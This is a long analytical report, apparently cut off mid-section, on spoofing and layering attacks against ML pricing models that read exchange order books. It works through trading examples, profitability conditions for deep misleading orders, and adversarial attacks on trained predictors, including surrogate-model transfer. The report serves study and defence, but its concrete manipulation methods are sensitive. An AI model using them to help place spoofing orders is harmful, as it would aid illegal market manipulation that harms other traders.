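# Manipulating a Learned Pricing Model with Orders Placed Deep in the Order Book

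## How a pricing model reads the order book

Most stock, futures and cryptocurrency exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders sorted by price. Many trading firms feed that list to a pricing model, which is fitted to past market data and outputs a fair price for the asset or a forecast of its next move. The firm then quotes or trades on the output. Anyone with access to the exchange can change the model's inputs by adding orders to the list. Orders far from the current price are a cheap way to do this because they show up in the data but seldom trade.

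### Orders, levels and queues

A limit order commits a trader to buy or sell a given quantity at a stated price or better. If nobody on the other side will meet that price, the order rests in the book. A market order trades at once with the best resting orders on the other side. Here is a small book, with prices in dollars and sizes in shares:

| Level | Buy size | Buy price | Sell price | Sell size |
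|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.00 | 10.01 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 9.99 | 10.02 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 9.98 | 10.03 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 9.97 | 10.04 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 9.96 | 10.05 | 100 |

The best prices are 10.00 to buy and 10.01 to sell, and their average, 10.005, is the mid-price. The gap between them, called the spread, is one cent, so the half-spread is half a cent. One cent is also the tick here, the smallest price step the exchange allows. A deep order is an order at level 2 or beyond.

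Suppose a market order to buy 150 shares arrives. It takes all 100 shares at 10.01 and 50 of those at 10.02, so the best sell price becomes 10.02 and the mid-price rises to 10.01. If the sellers at 10.01 had cancelled their orders instead, the mid-price would have risen just as far without any trade.

Most exchanges fill orders at the best price first and, within a price, the oldest order first. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule price/time priority. A market order therefore reaches a deep order only if it is large enough to fill every order at a better price and every older order at the same price, as *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. If the market order fills only part of the deep order, the rest stays in the book.

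Suppose a trader adds a limit order to buy 500 shares at 9.97. Three hundred shares rest at better prices and 100 are ahead in the queue, so others must sell 400 shares before any of the new order trades (fewer if some of the buyers ahead cancel). Until then, the trader can withdraw it. The order changes only one number in the table, raising the size at the fourth buy level from 100 to 600, and leaves the best prices and the mid-price unchanged.

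### From the book to a quote or a trade

Recent models usually take snapshots of ten levels on each side of the order book. Each snapshot contains 40 numbers, a price and a total size for each level, and a model typically takes a run of snapshots. In *Event History Over Scale*, Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues (2026) compared several models of this type with two that instead take the exchange's sequence of individual order submissions, cancellations and executions. A snapshot shows 600 shares at 9.97 but not whether they belong to one trader or six, while the message stream shows a single 500-share submission and later its cancellation. Both kinds of input include the deep order. In the message data, one of the seven values that Schaurecker and colleagues record for each message is its distance in ticks from the best price.

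Some designers summarize the price levels before passing them to the model. Any input computed from order sizes at several price levels is a depth feature. One common example is imbalance, which is displayed buy size minus displayed sell size, divided by their sum. Another is the size-weighted average price, which weights each displayed price by the size displayed there. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) reduced all twenty levels to that one average. Their models used a minute of these averages, or 6,000 values, to forecast ten seconds ahead.

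The output is most often one of three classes: up, flat or down. In the tests by Schaurecker and colleagues the shortest horizon was about half a second for Apple shares, five seconds for Bank of America and two minutes for European intraday electricity. Other models output a number. Manoharan, Baltakys and colleagues (2026), in *UQ-LOB*, forecast the size of the move in ticks together with a margin of error, so that a firm can act only on the forecasts the model marks as reliable. Restricting their test to the most confident tenth of five-second forecasts raised the score for up and down calls from 0.42 to 0.57. (The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops with missed moves and with false alarms.)

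The firm's next step depends on its execution rules, which allow for fees, delays and regulation. Goldblum and colleagues describe the simplest kind, which is to trade when the signal crosses a threshold. In *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026) used three-second forecasts in two kinds of simulated trading. A taker trades immediately against resting orders, while a maker posts limit orders and waits. In the small book, if the model put the fair price at 10.02, a taker would buy at 10.01, and a maker selling at 10.01 would cancel and offer at a higher price.

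All of this happens too fast for a person to check. The smaller message-based model of Schaurecker and colleagues takes about half a millisecond on a laptop processor, and Hong and colleagues moved the model into the network switch to reduce the time to microseconds. Delay matters because forecasts go out of date. The best score on Apple shares fell from 0.667 at the half-second horizon to 0.400 at roughly five seconds.

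### Why models use depth at all

If deep orders seldom trade, a designer could leave them out, and some do. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk omit the deep levels to reduce noise and still get usable forecasts. Even designers who use depth limit how many levels they include. Manoharan and colleagues discard events beyond ten levels, and *Painting the market* (2025) reports that earlier models set the same limit on the reasoning that the first level holds 80% of the information, 90% of orders never fill, and anything past the tenth level therefore adds noise.

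The argument for including deep levels of the book is that resting orders there show how much people want to buy or sell at prices the market has not reached yet, and how far a large trade would push the price. Recent evidence supports this, though less firmly than one might expect given how popular ten-level inputs are. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on bitcoin and ether orders from the exchange Coinbase, with inputs that weight each new limit order by its size, age and distance from the best price. They found that distance is critical to forecasting the mid-price.

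*Exploring Microstructural Dynamics in Cryptocurrency Limit Order Books* (Wang, 2025) reports the largest gain. Wang's model correctly forecast whether bitcoin would rise or fall 58% of the time with five or ten levels and 71.5% with forty. That gap is hard to take at face value, partly because the data cover only part of one day. Wang also dropped every snapshot that lacked the required number of levels, which left 5,442 test cases at forty levels and 18,336 at five, so the two accuracies were measured on different sets of snapshots. The smoothing filter, as he describes it, fits a curve through the ten snapshots before and the ten after each moment. This would put a second of future data into the inputs, and more inputs would contain it with forty levels than with five.

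To fit a model onto a network switch, Hong and colleagues had to cut their inputs from ten levels of the order book to three. The F1 score of one model type, a random forest, fell from 0.59 to 0.45 for the utility Exelon but barely changed for Diamondback Energy, from 0.56 to 0.55. The switch also required a far smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the Exelon loss came from using fewer levels.

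*How informative is the Order Book Beyond the Best Levels?* (Tran, Kanniainen and Iosifidis, 2022) is an older study with a cleaner design. It removed levels from the inputs of two types of neural network and retrained them, using ten days of orders in five Helsinki-listed and two US stocks. The best prices carried most of the information, and the deeper levels improved performance by two to three percent. That gain is small, but profitable models beat guessing by only a few percentage points, according to Goldblum and colleagues, so it is enough to explain why firms would keep the deep levels in. Newer designs also tend to keep them. *TensorLOB* (Gu and Mandic, 2026) keeps the ten levels separate until the final classification and reports better accuracy than earlier models on a standard benchmark.

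Tran and colleagues also found that importance declines from the first level to the fourth and is then roughly flat. For an adversary that is convenient. If level 10 matters to a model about as much as level 5, an order can move further from danger and lose little of its influence. (How much a level adds to accuracy and how strongly the output reacts to extra size there are separate quantities, so this is a reason for suspicion and no more.)

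### The attack in four steps

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they fill. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different price levels. The version that concerns pricing models needs two orders, one that the adversary wants filled and a misleading one placed only to change what others infer.

Suppose the adversary holds 100 shares. It could sell them immediately at 10.00, but it places a limit order to sell them at 10.01, behind the 100 shares already offered at that price. The book now displays 500 shares to buy and 600 to sell, an imbalance of −0.09.

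1. The adversary places the misleading order, to buy 500 shares at 9.97. Displayed buy size doubles to 1,000 and the imbalance jumps to 0.25. The mid-price is still 10.005.
2. The model's output moves. In its training data a heavy buy side tended to come before a rise, so the forecast changes from flat to up.
3. The model's owner acts on the forecast, in this case by sending an order to buy 200 shares at 10.01.
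4. The owner's order takes the 100 shares at the front of the queue and then the adversary's 100. The adversary cancels the misleading order.

The adversary has earned one cent a share more than it would have from an immediate sale, or one dollar in total before fees. The owner holds 200 shares bought on a signal that no longer exists. If the owner had been a market maker in a market with a wider gap between the best buy and sell prices, it would have raised its buy price instead, and the adversary would have sold to it at that price.

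Any of the steps can fail. A model that uses only the best prices gives the same output before and after step 1. More generally, *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) points out that spoofing works only to the extent that traders use the book to make decisions. The forecast may also move without crossing the owner's threshold. Or a large seller may arrive. A market order to sell 500 shares would use up the 400 ahead of the misleading order and leave the adversary with 100 unwanted shares in a falling market. The adversary places the order deep in the book to reduce this risk, because at the best price, Fabre and Challet note, any algorithm looking to unload a large position might trade with it. The exposure is also usually short. One alleged episode that Wang and colleagues reproduce lasted 0.6 seconds.

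### How it differs from data poisoning and from hacking a feed

Wang and colleagues class spoofing as a decision-time attack, meaning that the adversary changes the input to a finished model when it is used. The four steps above do not change the model's parameters. The effect fades once the order leaves the book, although a model that takes in the last minute of data will still have the order in its input for another minute. In data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker alters a model's training data, so the finished model is wrong until somebody retrains it. The two kinds of attack can overlap, because a firm that retrains on recent market data will train on whatever misleading orders that data contains.

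The adversary misleads the model by placing a real order on the exchange, whereas hacking a data feed means tampering with messages between the exchange and the model. A firm can catch tampering by comparing two feeds or checking against the exchange's own record, but those checks would not reveal this order as misleading, because it is in the book and appears in every trader's copy. Placing orders lets the adversary write directly into the model's input. Goldblum and colleagues contrast this with attacks on image recognition, where an attacker may have to alter a physical object such as a stop sign and hope that the change still shows up in the camera's image. The order is also binding, so the adversary must pay if someone trades with it. It is misleading only because it gives the impression that the adversary wants the trade.

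### Why the law looks at intent

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 outlawed spoofing in US futures and related markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. For shares, US authorities rely on older and broader bans on fraud and manipulation. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, prohibits orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and expressly covers cancellations and algorithmic strategies. A trader can defend an order by showing legitimate reasons and an accepted market practice. Regulators can impose administrative penalties under the regulation without proving intent, while the companion directive on criminal penalties deals with intentional conduct. Intent matters so much because spoofing looks like ordinary trading. Most limit orders are cancelled, often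 because a market maker is updating its prices, and a ban on cancelling would stop makers from quoting at all. An investor who sincerely bids for 500 shares at 9.97 and then cancels has broken no rule, but that order moves the imbalance, and any model that depends on it, just as much as the adversary's did.

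## Theory: how far a deep order moves a feature, and when that pays

A depth feature's formula determines how far an order moves it and where in the book an order of a given size has the most effect. That location differs sharply between features that look interchangeable.

### How far one order moves each feature

The size-weighted average price is the easiest feature to move with a deep order. If the average is A and the total displayed size is V, adding an order of q shares at price p moves the average by exactly q(p − A)/(V + q). A single share moves it by about (p − A)/V, so a share has more effect the further its price is from the average.

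In the example book, V is 1,000 shares and A is 10.005. A new order to buy 100 shares at 9.96 is 4.5 cents below the average. It moves the average by 100 × (−0.045)/1,100, or −0.0041, to 10.0009. The same order at 10.00 is half a cent below the average and has one-ninth of the effect.

The average falls even though the new order is a buy. If a model's fair price rises with the average, more interest in buying at low prices will lower the fair price, and an adversary who wanted to raise it would have to add sell orders high in the book. (Fitting might also produce a negative coefficient on the average, which would reverse this, so the formula alone does not tell an adversary which way to push.)

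An order's effect on the imbalance, by contrast, does not depend on its price. With displayed buy size B and sell size S, one more buy share adds about 2S/(B + S)² to the imbalance. An extra 100 shares to buy move it from 0 to 0.091 at any level. Each further share adds slightly less, so an order for 500 shares brings the imbalance to 0.33 and one for 5,000 shares only to 0.83.

A designer can also compute the imbalance from weighted order sizes, giving distant orders less weight. Here the weights are 1 at the best price, 1/2 at the second level, 1/4 at the third and so on. The table shows each feature after a new order to buy 100 shares. Before the order, the average is 10.0050 and both imbalances are zero.

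| Price of new order | Size-weighted average price | Unweighted imbalance | Imbalance with halving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 10.0045 | 0.091 | 0.205 |
| 9.99 | 10.0036 | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| 9.98 | 10.0027 | 0.091 | 0.061 |
| 9.97 | 10.0018 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| 9.96 | 10.0009 | 0.091 | 0.016 |

Halving the weight at each level means a deep order must be larger, but it can still work. An adversary needs 97 shares at the best price, 388 at the third level or 1,550 at the fifth to bring the weighted imbalance to 0.2. The network that Fabre and Challet trained uses a continuous version of this weighting, exp(−η × distance). If η is 0.69 per tick, the weight halves with every tick.

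How far the forecast then moves depends on the fitted model. In a linear model, the forecast changes by the feature's coefficient times the change in the feature. In a neural network, the effect of the same order can vary with the rest of the input. Whether the order causes a trade also depends on the owner's trading rule. If the owner buys only when the weighted imbalance passes 0.2, a 500-share order at 9.98 triggers a purchase by bringing the imbalance to 0.24, but the same order at 9.97 brings it only to 0.14.

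### The distance trade-off

Moving the misleading order away from the best price makes it safer and, for some features, weaker. The adversary's expected profit is

gain on the wanted order − (chance that the misleading order fills × loss if it does) − fees.

The adversary from the earlier example has 100 shares to sell and places a misleading order to buy 500. The owner's model uses the halving weights. Every other number here is invented. The chance that the owner buys from the adversary rises one for one with the imbalance, and selling the 100 shares to the owner earns an extra cent a share, or $1. If the misleading order fills, the adversary resells the 500 shares one cent lower and loses $5. Fees are 10 cents an attempt.

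| Price of misleading order | Expected gain (cents) | Chance of a fill | Expected loss (cents) | Profit after fees (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 56.3 | 30% | 150.0 | −103.7 |
| 9.99 | 39.2 | 8% | 40.0 | −10.8 |
| 9.98 | 24.4 | 2% | 10.0 | +4.4 |
| 9.97 | 13.9 | 1% | 5.0 | −1.1 |
| 9.96 | 7.5 | 0.5% | 2.5 | −5.0 |

The order is profitable only at the third level. Closer in, it fills too often, and further out it barely moves the imbalance. This result depends on how the imbalance weights each level. With unweighted imbalance, the expected gain would be 33.3 cents at every level, and profit would keep rising with distance, to 20.8 cents at 9.96. The adversary would then place the order at the deepest level the model uses. The incentive to go deep is even stronger with the size-weighted average price, because distance both increases the order's effect and makes it less likely to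 fill.

### Fabre and Challet's expected cost

Fabre and Challet express the trade-off as an expected cost, which is the sum of each outcome's cost multiplied by its probability. The formula covers a fill of the wanted order, a fill of the misleading order, and a forced liquidation, where the trader has to finish with a market order. It also includes the exchange's fees, which differ between resting orders and market orders. Spoofing counts as profitable if the expected cost of trading with the misleading order in place is lower than that of trading honestly.

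A more distant order has a smaller weight in the network's input, so it shifts the forecast less, and it needs a larger price move before it fills. To get fill probabilities from a forecast of the mid-price, Fabre and Challet assume that an order fills in full once the mid-price crosses its price, and never in part. That assumption makes misleading orders look safer than they are. In the example book, a market order to sell 300 shares would fill every buy order down to 9.98 while the mid-price fell only to 9.99.

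### A condition for each level of the book

In *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*, Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) derive a test that applies level by level. They begin with a trader who wants to buy two shares from a book that offers one share at 10, one at 11 and so on. Buying immediately costs 21. Waiting one period costs 19 if the book shifts down by one and 23 if it shifts up by one, for an average of 19 + 4p, where p is the chance of a rise. A misleading sell order lowers p, but with probability q somebody buys from it, and the trader loses 1 in buying the share back. The average cost is then 19 + 4p + q. If the misleading order lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, the trader saves money as long as q is below 0.4.

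The full model gives each level k a weight w in the imbalance, and the weights add up to one. It measures imbalance, i, as the buy side's share of the weighted total, so that ½ means a balanced book. The other quantities are:

- ρ, the quantity the trader wants, divided by the size displayed at one level;
- μ, the average price move, in ticks, when the book is entirely on one side;
- Q, the chance that a market order runs past level k during the period;
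- ν, the average distance in ticks by which market orders run past it, counting zero when they do not.

In a book with the same size at every price, a trader cannot profit from a misleading order if, at every level,

2ρμ · i(1 − i) · w ≤ ρQ + ν.

The left side is the benefit of the first misleading share, and the right side is its expected cost. Checking the first share is enough because each further share moves the imbalance less and costs more to buy back. A misleading order has the most effect when the book is balanced, because the term i(1 − i) is largest then.

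In the example book, the trader wants to buy 100 shares, so ρ is 1, and equal weights over five levels make w 0.2. If μ is 0.4 ticks, which is about what Tao and colleagues estimated for several of the ten Toronto-listed stocks they fitted, the left side of the formula is 0.04. If market orders that run past the level do so by one tick, ν equals Q, and the misleading order pays only if Q is below 2%. With the halving weights, w at the fifth level is 0.032 and the limit drops to about 0.3%.

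The profit can be small even when the test is passed. With equal weights and Q at 1%, Tao and colleagues' formula for the best size gives a misleading order of about 119 shares, which lowers i from 0.50 to 0.447. The trader gains 4.3 cents from the lower price and expects to lose 3.1 cents to unwanted fills, leaving an expected profit of 1.2 cents on a purchase worth about $1,000. The model leaves out fees.

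Q and ν both shrink with depth. If the weight w shrank faster, the best place for the misleading order would be near the front of the book. Tao and colleagues found that the weights did not decline over the few levels they estimated, and they conclude that spoofing is most likely at a "reasonable distance" from the best price.

The paper's appendix considers a trader with nothing to buy or sell who tries a round trip, buying at the manipulated price and selling once the price recovers. If both trades are market orders, the trader pays the half-spread twice, so the round trip is profitable only if the manipulation pushes i below ½ − Δ/μ, where Δ is the half-spread in ticks. When the spread is one tick, Δ is ½ and μ must exceed one tick. The largest estimated μ was 0.47. On those numbers the round trip is never profitable, and the attack is useful only to someone who already has a position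 to trade or who can earn the spread with limit orders.

### Adding time and an expected fine

Tao and colleagues model a single period with no penalty. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, give the trader five minutes to sell 30 shares of Intel and charge an expected fine for every second a misleading order is in the book. The misleading orders always rest at the best buy price, so the model does not examine the effect of distance. At each moment the trader compares spoofing with waiting on a genuine sell order. Spoofing speeds up sales and makes the price of the unsold shares drift upward, but it exposes the trader to the fine and the risk of buying more shares by accident.

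The manipulator benefits because other traders react to the misleading order. In Nasdaq data for October 2017, market orders to buy Intel arrived 0.27 times a second when orders at the best prices were heavily tilted towards buying, and about 0.05 times a second otherwise. A successful misleading order therefore makes a genuine sell order fill about five times as often. Cartea and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 10,000 shares to turn a sell-heavy Intel book into a buy-heavy one, while the average limit order was for only about 300.

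Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trader who faced no fine made $12.13 more on average than an honest one, on a sale worth about $3,000. With an expected fine of 2.7 cents a second, the advantage was $7.07 before deducting the fine. At 4 cents a second, the trader's best strategy was never to spoof.

The trader who faced no fine also bought between nine and ten shares by accident in an average run and resold them at a profit, which conflicts with the loss term in the simple trade-off. The resale was profitable because traders in the simulation believe the displayed orders for the full five minutes. In a related set of runs, the price ended 52 cents higher on average than it would have without spoofing. Real traders would presumably become suspicious sooner, so it seems safer to treat the $12.13 as an upper limit.

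No person needs to design the strategy. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, models a market maker that leaves its quoting to a learning algorithm. The algorithm can choose only ordinary actions, none labelled as manipulation. Under certain conditions on fill probabilities, the most profitable sequence of those actions still manipulates the book, and does so more often when the market maker is more willing to hold inventory. The result also holds when the model is extended to several price levels. In this model too, the market maker wants some manipulative orders to fill, and spoofing is the special case in which it would rather they did not.

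### Why traders who expect false orders still react

In the models of Tao and Cartea and their colleagues, the rest of the market treats the orders in the book as genuine. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows that the attack can still work when everybody knows that some orders are false.

In the model, an asset is worth either 1 or −1, with equal probability. A share α of traders know which, and the rest buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A competitive market maker sets each price at the asset's expected value, given the orders so far. Somebody who simply buys pays α, because with probability α the buyer knows the asset is worth 1, and otherwise its expected value is still 0.

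Suppose the market maker sees a sell order placed and cancelled, followed by a purchase. It cannot tell whether this was one spoofer or two unrelated traders, the first of whom had an honest reason to cancel. If it was a spoofer, the only real information is the purchase, and the asset's expected value is α. If it was two unrelated traders, the sell order and the purchase offset each other, and the expected value is zero. The market maker averages the two cases and charges α times the probability that it is facing a spoofer. This is less than α as long as some honest traders cancel, so the spoofer gets a discount even though the market maker knows exactly how common spoofing is. If the market maker ignored cancelled orders, it would lose the information in the honest ones.

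The discount shrinks as spoofers multiply, because a cancelled order becomes more suspicious. Traders take up spoofing until the discount equals the expected penalty, k. Let c be the chance that an honest trader cancels and m the share of traders in a position to spoof. The share who do so is then

c(1 − m)(α − k)(1 − α²) / 2k,

or zero if this is negative, and m if it exceeds m. With invented values of 0.6 for c, 0.3 for m and 0.2 for k, nobody spoofs when 20% or fewer of traders are informed. The share of spoofers is 10% when 30% are informed, peaks at about 27% when 65% are, and falls back to 14% when 90% are.

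The rise and fall have separate causes. When few traders are informed, orders carry little information and hardly move the price, so a spoofer gains little from a false one. When most are informed, honest orders nearly all go in the same direction, and a sell order followed by a purchase reveals the spoofer. Between these extremes, more honest cancellations increase spoofing because they make false orders harder to detect. Williams and Skrzypacz note that high-frequency market makers may attract spoofers through their honest cancellations, without manipulating the market themselves.

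Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, tested these predictions on 127 Canadian stocks in 2010 and 2011, using data that identify each trader by a masked code. As the model predicts, apparent spoofing was most common on days when a stock's prices were neither very efficient nor very inefficient. For five days after the US Securities and Exchange Commission published manipulation cases, it also fell in stocks with a US listing relative to those without one, which suggests that the expected penalty matters. Their filter counts only misleading orders priced better than the current best price, so the findings support the account of incentives but don't show whether it holds for deep orders. Simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, also support the prediction on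 the liquid side of the peak, since spoofing earned substantially less in highly liquid markets.

Williams and Skrzypacz model traders who cancel market orders. Their model includes no order book, and distance from the best price plays no role, but they expect the same forces to apply to limit orders placed far away. The argument carries over fairly well to a fitted pricing model. Such a model also learns the average outcome after a given pattern of orders, honest and false together, so some false orders in the training data will weaken its response to depth without removing it. But the market maker in the theory always knows the current share of spoofers, while a fitted model keeps the response it learned until somebody retrains it. If spoofing becomes more common in the meantime, the model will react too strongly.

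### What must hold for the attack to pay

Williams and Skrzypacz expect spoofing wherever honest traders sometimes cancel, their cancelled orders affect prices, and regulators catch only some offenders. An attack on one particular model from deep in the book needs more than that:

- The model reads the level where the misleading order rests and gives it enough weight for an affordable order to change what the owner does.
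- The owner trades or changes its quotes before the adversary withdraws the order.
- Market orders reach that level rarely enough, relative to its weight, for the expected gain to exceed the expected loss.
- The adversary has something to buy or sell anyway, or can earn the spread with limit orders.
- The expected penalty for an attempt is smaller than the profit from it.

The last condition is harder to meet than the size of the other terms suggests. The Dodd–Frank Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for each count of spoofing. In the invented example, each attempt earns 4.4 cents, so a risk-neutral adversary would expect to lose money if more than about one attempt in 23 million led to the maximum fine. If every order were a thousand times larger, in a book a thousand times deeper, the limit would still be about one in 23,000.

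## Attacks on trained price predictors

The conditions so far come from formulas with known weights. A trained neural network can have millions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them how far a given deep order will move the forecast. Researchers have instead added orders to recorded market data and compared the model's forecasts with and without them. Goldblum and colleagues appear to have been the first to do this with price predictors that use the order book. They meant their attacks partly as a stress test for a model's owner and partly as an estimate of what a hostile trader could achieve.

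### Three stocks and nine models

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order data from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, with a snapshot every hundredth of a second. They kept only the first hour of each trading day, when activity is heaviest. For each stock, they used 16 days for training and four for testing. The models used the minute of size-weighted average prices described earlier to predict whether that average would rise, fall or stay roughly level ten seconds later.

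Each stock had three models. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A feed-forward network passes the whole minute of data through four layers of 8,000 units. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, processes the values in time order and keeps a running summary.

Accuracy on the test days ranged from 34.2% to 37.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues put the sampling error at about half a percentage point, but they calculated it as if their 10,000 test inputs were independent. Four hours of test data contain only 240 separate minutes, so the inputs overlap heavily and the real uncertainty is larger. Some of the nine models may have been no better than guessing.

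### How an added order stays in the data

The adversary in the study may add whole shares at any of the twenty displayed prices. It cannot create a new price level, and it never cancels.

Suppose the adversary adds an order for 500 shares at 9.97 to the small book from the start of the report, twenty seconds into the minute. Every later snapshot that shows 9.97 then includes 500 extra shares at that price, whether it is the fourth buy level or, after a fall, the second. Once the historical record contains any trade at 9.97, the whole order counts as filled and drops out of later snapshots.

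That fill rule puts the adversary at a disadvantage, since in a real queue the older orders at 9.97 would trade first. The rest of the simulation favors the adversary because all other orders and trades stay exactly as they were in 2019, so no trader reacts to the new order by bidding above it, canceling or selling into it.

Goldblum and colleagues measured the capital the adversary would need and the cost of the attack. Capital is the total value of the adversary's orders if all of them filled. Cost is the change in the value of its cash and shares by the end of the minute. The average cost was under a dollar before fees, because few orders filled in so short a time and prices rose about as much as they fell.

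### Orders fitted to one minute of data

The first attack works on one input at a time. A program calculates how much extra size at each price and moment would increase the model's error, adds size in proportion, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. It stops once the model makes any wrong forecast or the orders exceed $100,000 in value. For comparison, Goldblum and colleagues also placed random orders, always worth more than $2 million. The table gives each model's accuracy in the three conditions and the average capital behind the orders the program chose.

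| Stock and model | No added orders | Random orders | Chosen orders | Capital for chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, recurrent | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| General Electric, linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric, feed-forward | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
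| General Electric, recurrent | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | $12,580 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
| Nvidia, recurrent | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

Orders worth about $24,000 lowered the Ford feed-forward network's accuracy by 29 points. They totaled roughly 2,700 shares at Ford's price of $9, or 0.4% of the displayed size. The random orders lowered the network's accuracy by only three points. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models withstand noise but not cleverly placed orders.

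The difference between chosen and random orders is less clear-cut than losses of 29 and 3 points suggest. A model that answered at random would still be right a third of the time, so random orders can hardly push accuracy below 33%. The three-point loss took the Ford network from 36.6% to 33.1%, erasing its entire advantage over guessing. The recurrent network for General Electric lost its advantage too. The chosen orders could push accuracy much lower because the program had the right answer to each input and kept adding orders until the model gave a different one.

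Random orders also land on both sides of the book, so their effects on the average partly cancel. A tougher comparison would be a simple order that needs no optimization, such as one large buy at the tenth level. The study does not include one, so its results don't show how much the optimization adds to what a human spoofer would do anyway.

No trader could carry out this attack, because it requires knowing which way the price will go, seeing the whole minute before placing the first order in it, and having the victim's model weights. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this and use the attack only to compare models. The feed-forward networks did better than the linear models on clean data but much worse under attack. The recurrent networks seemed sturdier, but Goldblum and colleagues suspect this is only because the error calculation gives the attack poor directions on that type of network,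 a problem known as gradient masking, and their next experiment supports that suspicion.

### Orders computed in advance on a surrogate model

To get closer to a usable attack, Goldblum and colleagues computed one fixed sequence of orders that pushes the model's prediction towards a chosen answer, such as "down", on many training inputs. The sequence specifies how many shares to add, how many levels from the best price to place them, and when in the minute to do so. Because it refers to levels rather than dollar prices, an adversary can prepare it beforehand and use it whatever the market is doing.

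They also dropped the assumption that the adversary has the target model's weights. The adversary instead trains its own surrogate model, computes the orders against it, and relies on the target responding similarly. The table shows how often the Ford sequences moved a forecast to the chosen answer. It counts only inputs that the target model had classified correctly and whose correct answer differed from the chosen one.

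| Target model | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feed-forward | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The orders came to about 1% of the displayed size. The recurrent network, which had looked the most robust, was the easiest to fool with orders computed on other models. An owner who tests a model only with the direct attack could therefore overestimate its robustness.

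The attack lost only some of its effectiveness when the orders were much smaller. In one example, an unrestricted sequence of orders amounting to 3.8% of the displayed size fooled the target on 157 of 341 inputs. When Goldblum and colleagues added a penalty for size, the sequence shrank to 0.9% of the displayed size and still fooled the target on 123.

These rates cover only inputs that the model classified correctly and that were outside the chosen class. The recurrent network was right on about 36% of inputs. If its correct answers were spread evenly over the three classes, about 24% of all inputs met both conditions, and fooling 40% of those amounts to roughly one input in ten. The study does not report what happened to the forecasts that were already wrong, although the model's owner trades on those too. It also gives no rate for random orders in this test.

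The surrogates also used the same stock, size-weighted average, one-minute window and ten-second horizon as their targets. The experiment therefore shows that an adversary does not need the victim's architecture or weights. It does not test whether the orders would still work against a model with different inputs, which are the part of a trading system an outsider is least able to guess.

### Why the orders gathered at the edges

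In the attacks on single inputs, the added orders were mostly at the outer levels of the book, much as in layering. Goldblum and colleagues note that their program found this pattern automatically, and that in one example a person could not tell the altered book from the original.

Most of this pattern follows from the choice of input, a size-weighted average price. A share moves that average more when its price is farther away. The program's budget was in dollars, and a Ford share costs nearly the same at the tenth level as at the first, so orders at the outer levels moved the average more per dollar. Those orders also take longer to fill, so under the simulation's rules they stay in the input longer. The pattern is good evidence about models built on this average, but weak evidence about models with other inputs, such as unweighted imbalance, where distance makes no difference.

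One of the precomputed sequences produced a "down" forecast by adding sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that the sequence either imitates downward momentum or creates a temporary dip or peak that the model predicts will reverse. The second explanation fits better with how the average is calculated. Sell orders are priced above the average and pull it up, so the sequence ends with a rise, and the model forecasts a fall back. A model trained to predict this average would plausibly learn such a rule, because the shift caused by a large deep order disappears when the trader cancels the order.

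### Why Nvidia was harder to attack

The attack barely worked on Nvidia, where accuracy fell by 8 points at most. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to rounding. The program computes orders in fractions of a share, then rounds them to whole shares. Rounding distorts the orders more when each share is expensive and makes up a larger part of a thin order book. Nvidia cost about $180 a share, twenty times as much as Ford, and had roughly a fifth of Ford's trading volume.

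Another possible reason is that ten price levels one cent apart span more than 1% of Ford's price but less than 0.06% of Nvidia's. Gaps between levels would widen Nvidia's range somewhat, but the adversary cannot push the average beyond the outermost displayed price, and an ordinary move in Nvidia's price could easily go past that point.

Under either explanation, expensive, thinly traded stocks could still be vulnerable. The rounding problem is specific to this program and its $100,000 limit, and an adversary who searched directly over whole shares might do better. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2021), by Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, argues that this kind of attack should work only on stocks with low trading volume, because the order book of a busy stock changes before the adversary has finished placing its orders. The one low-volume stock that Goldblum and colleagues tried was the hardest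 to attack, but they used a recorded market, which could not show this timing problem.

### From a wrong forecast to a profit

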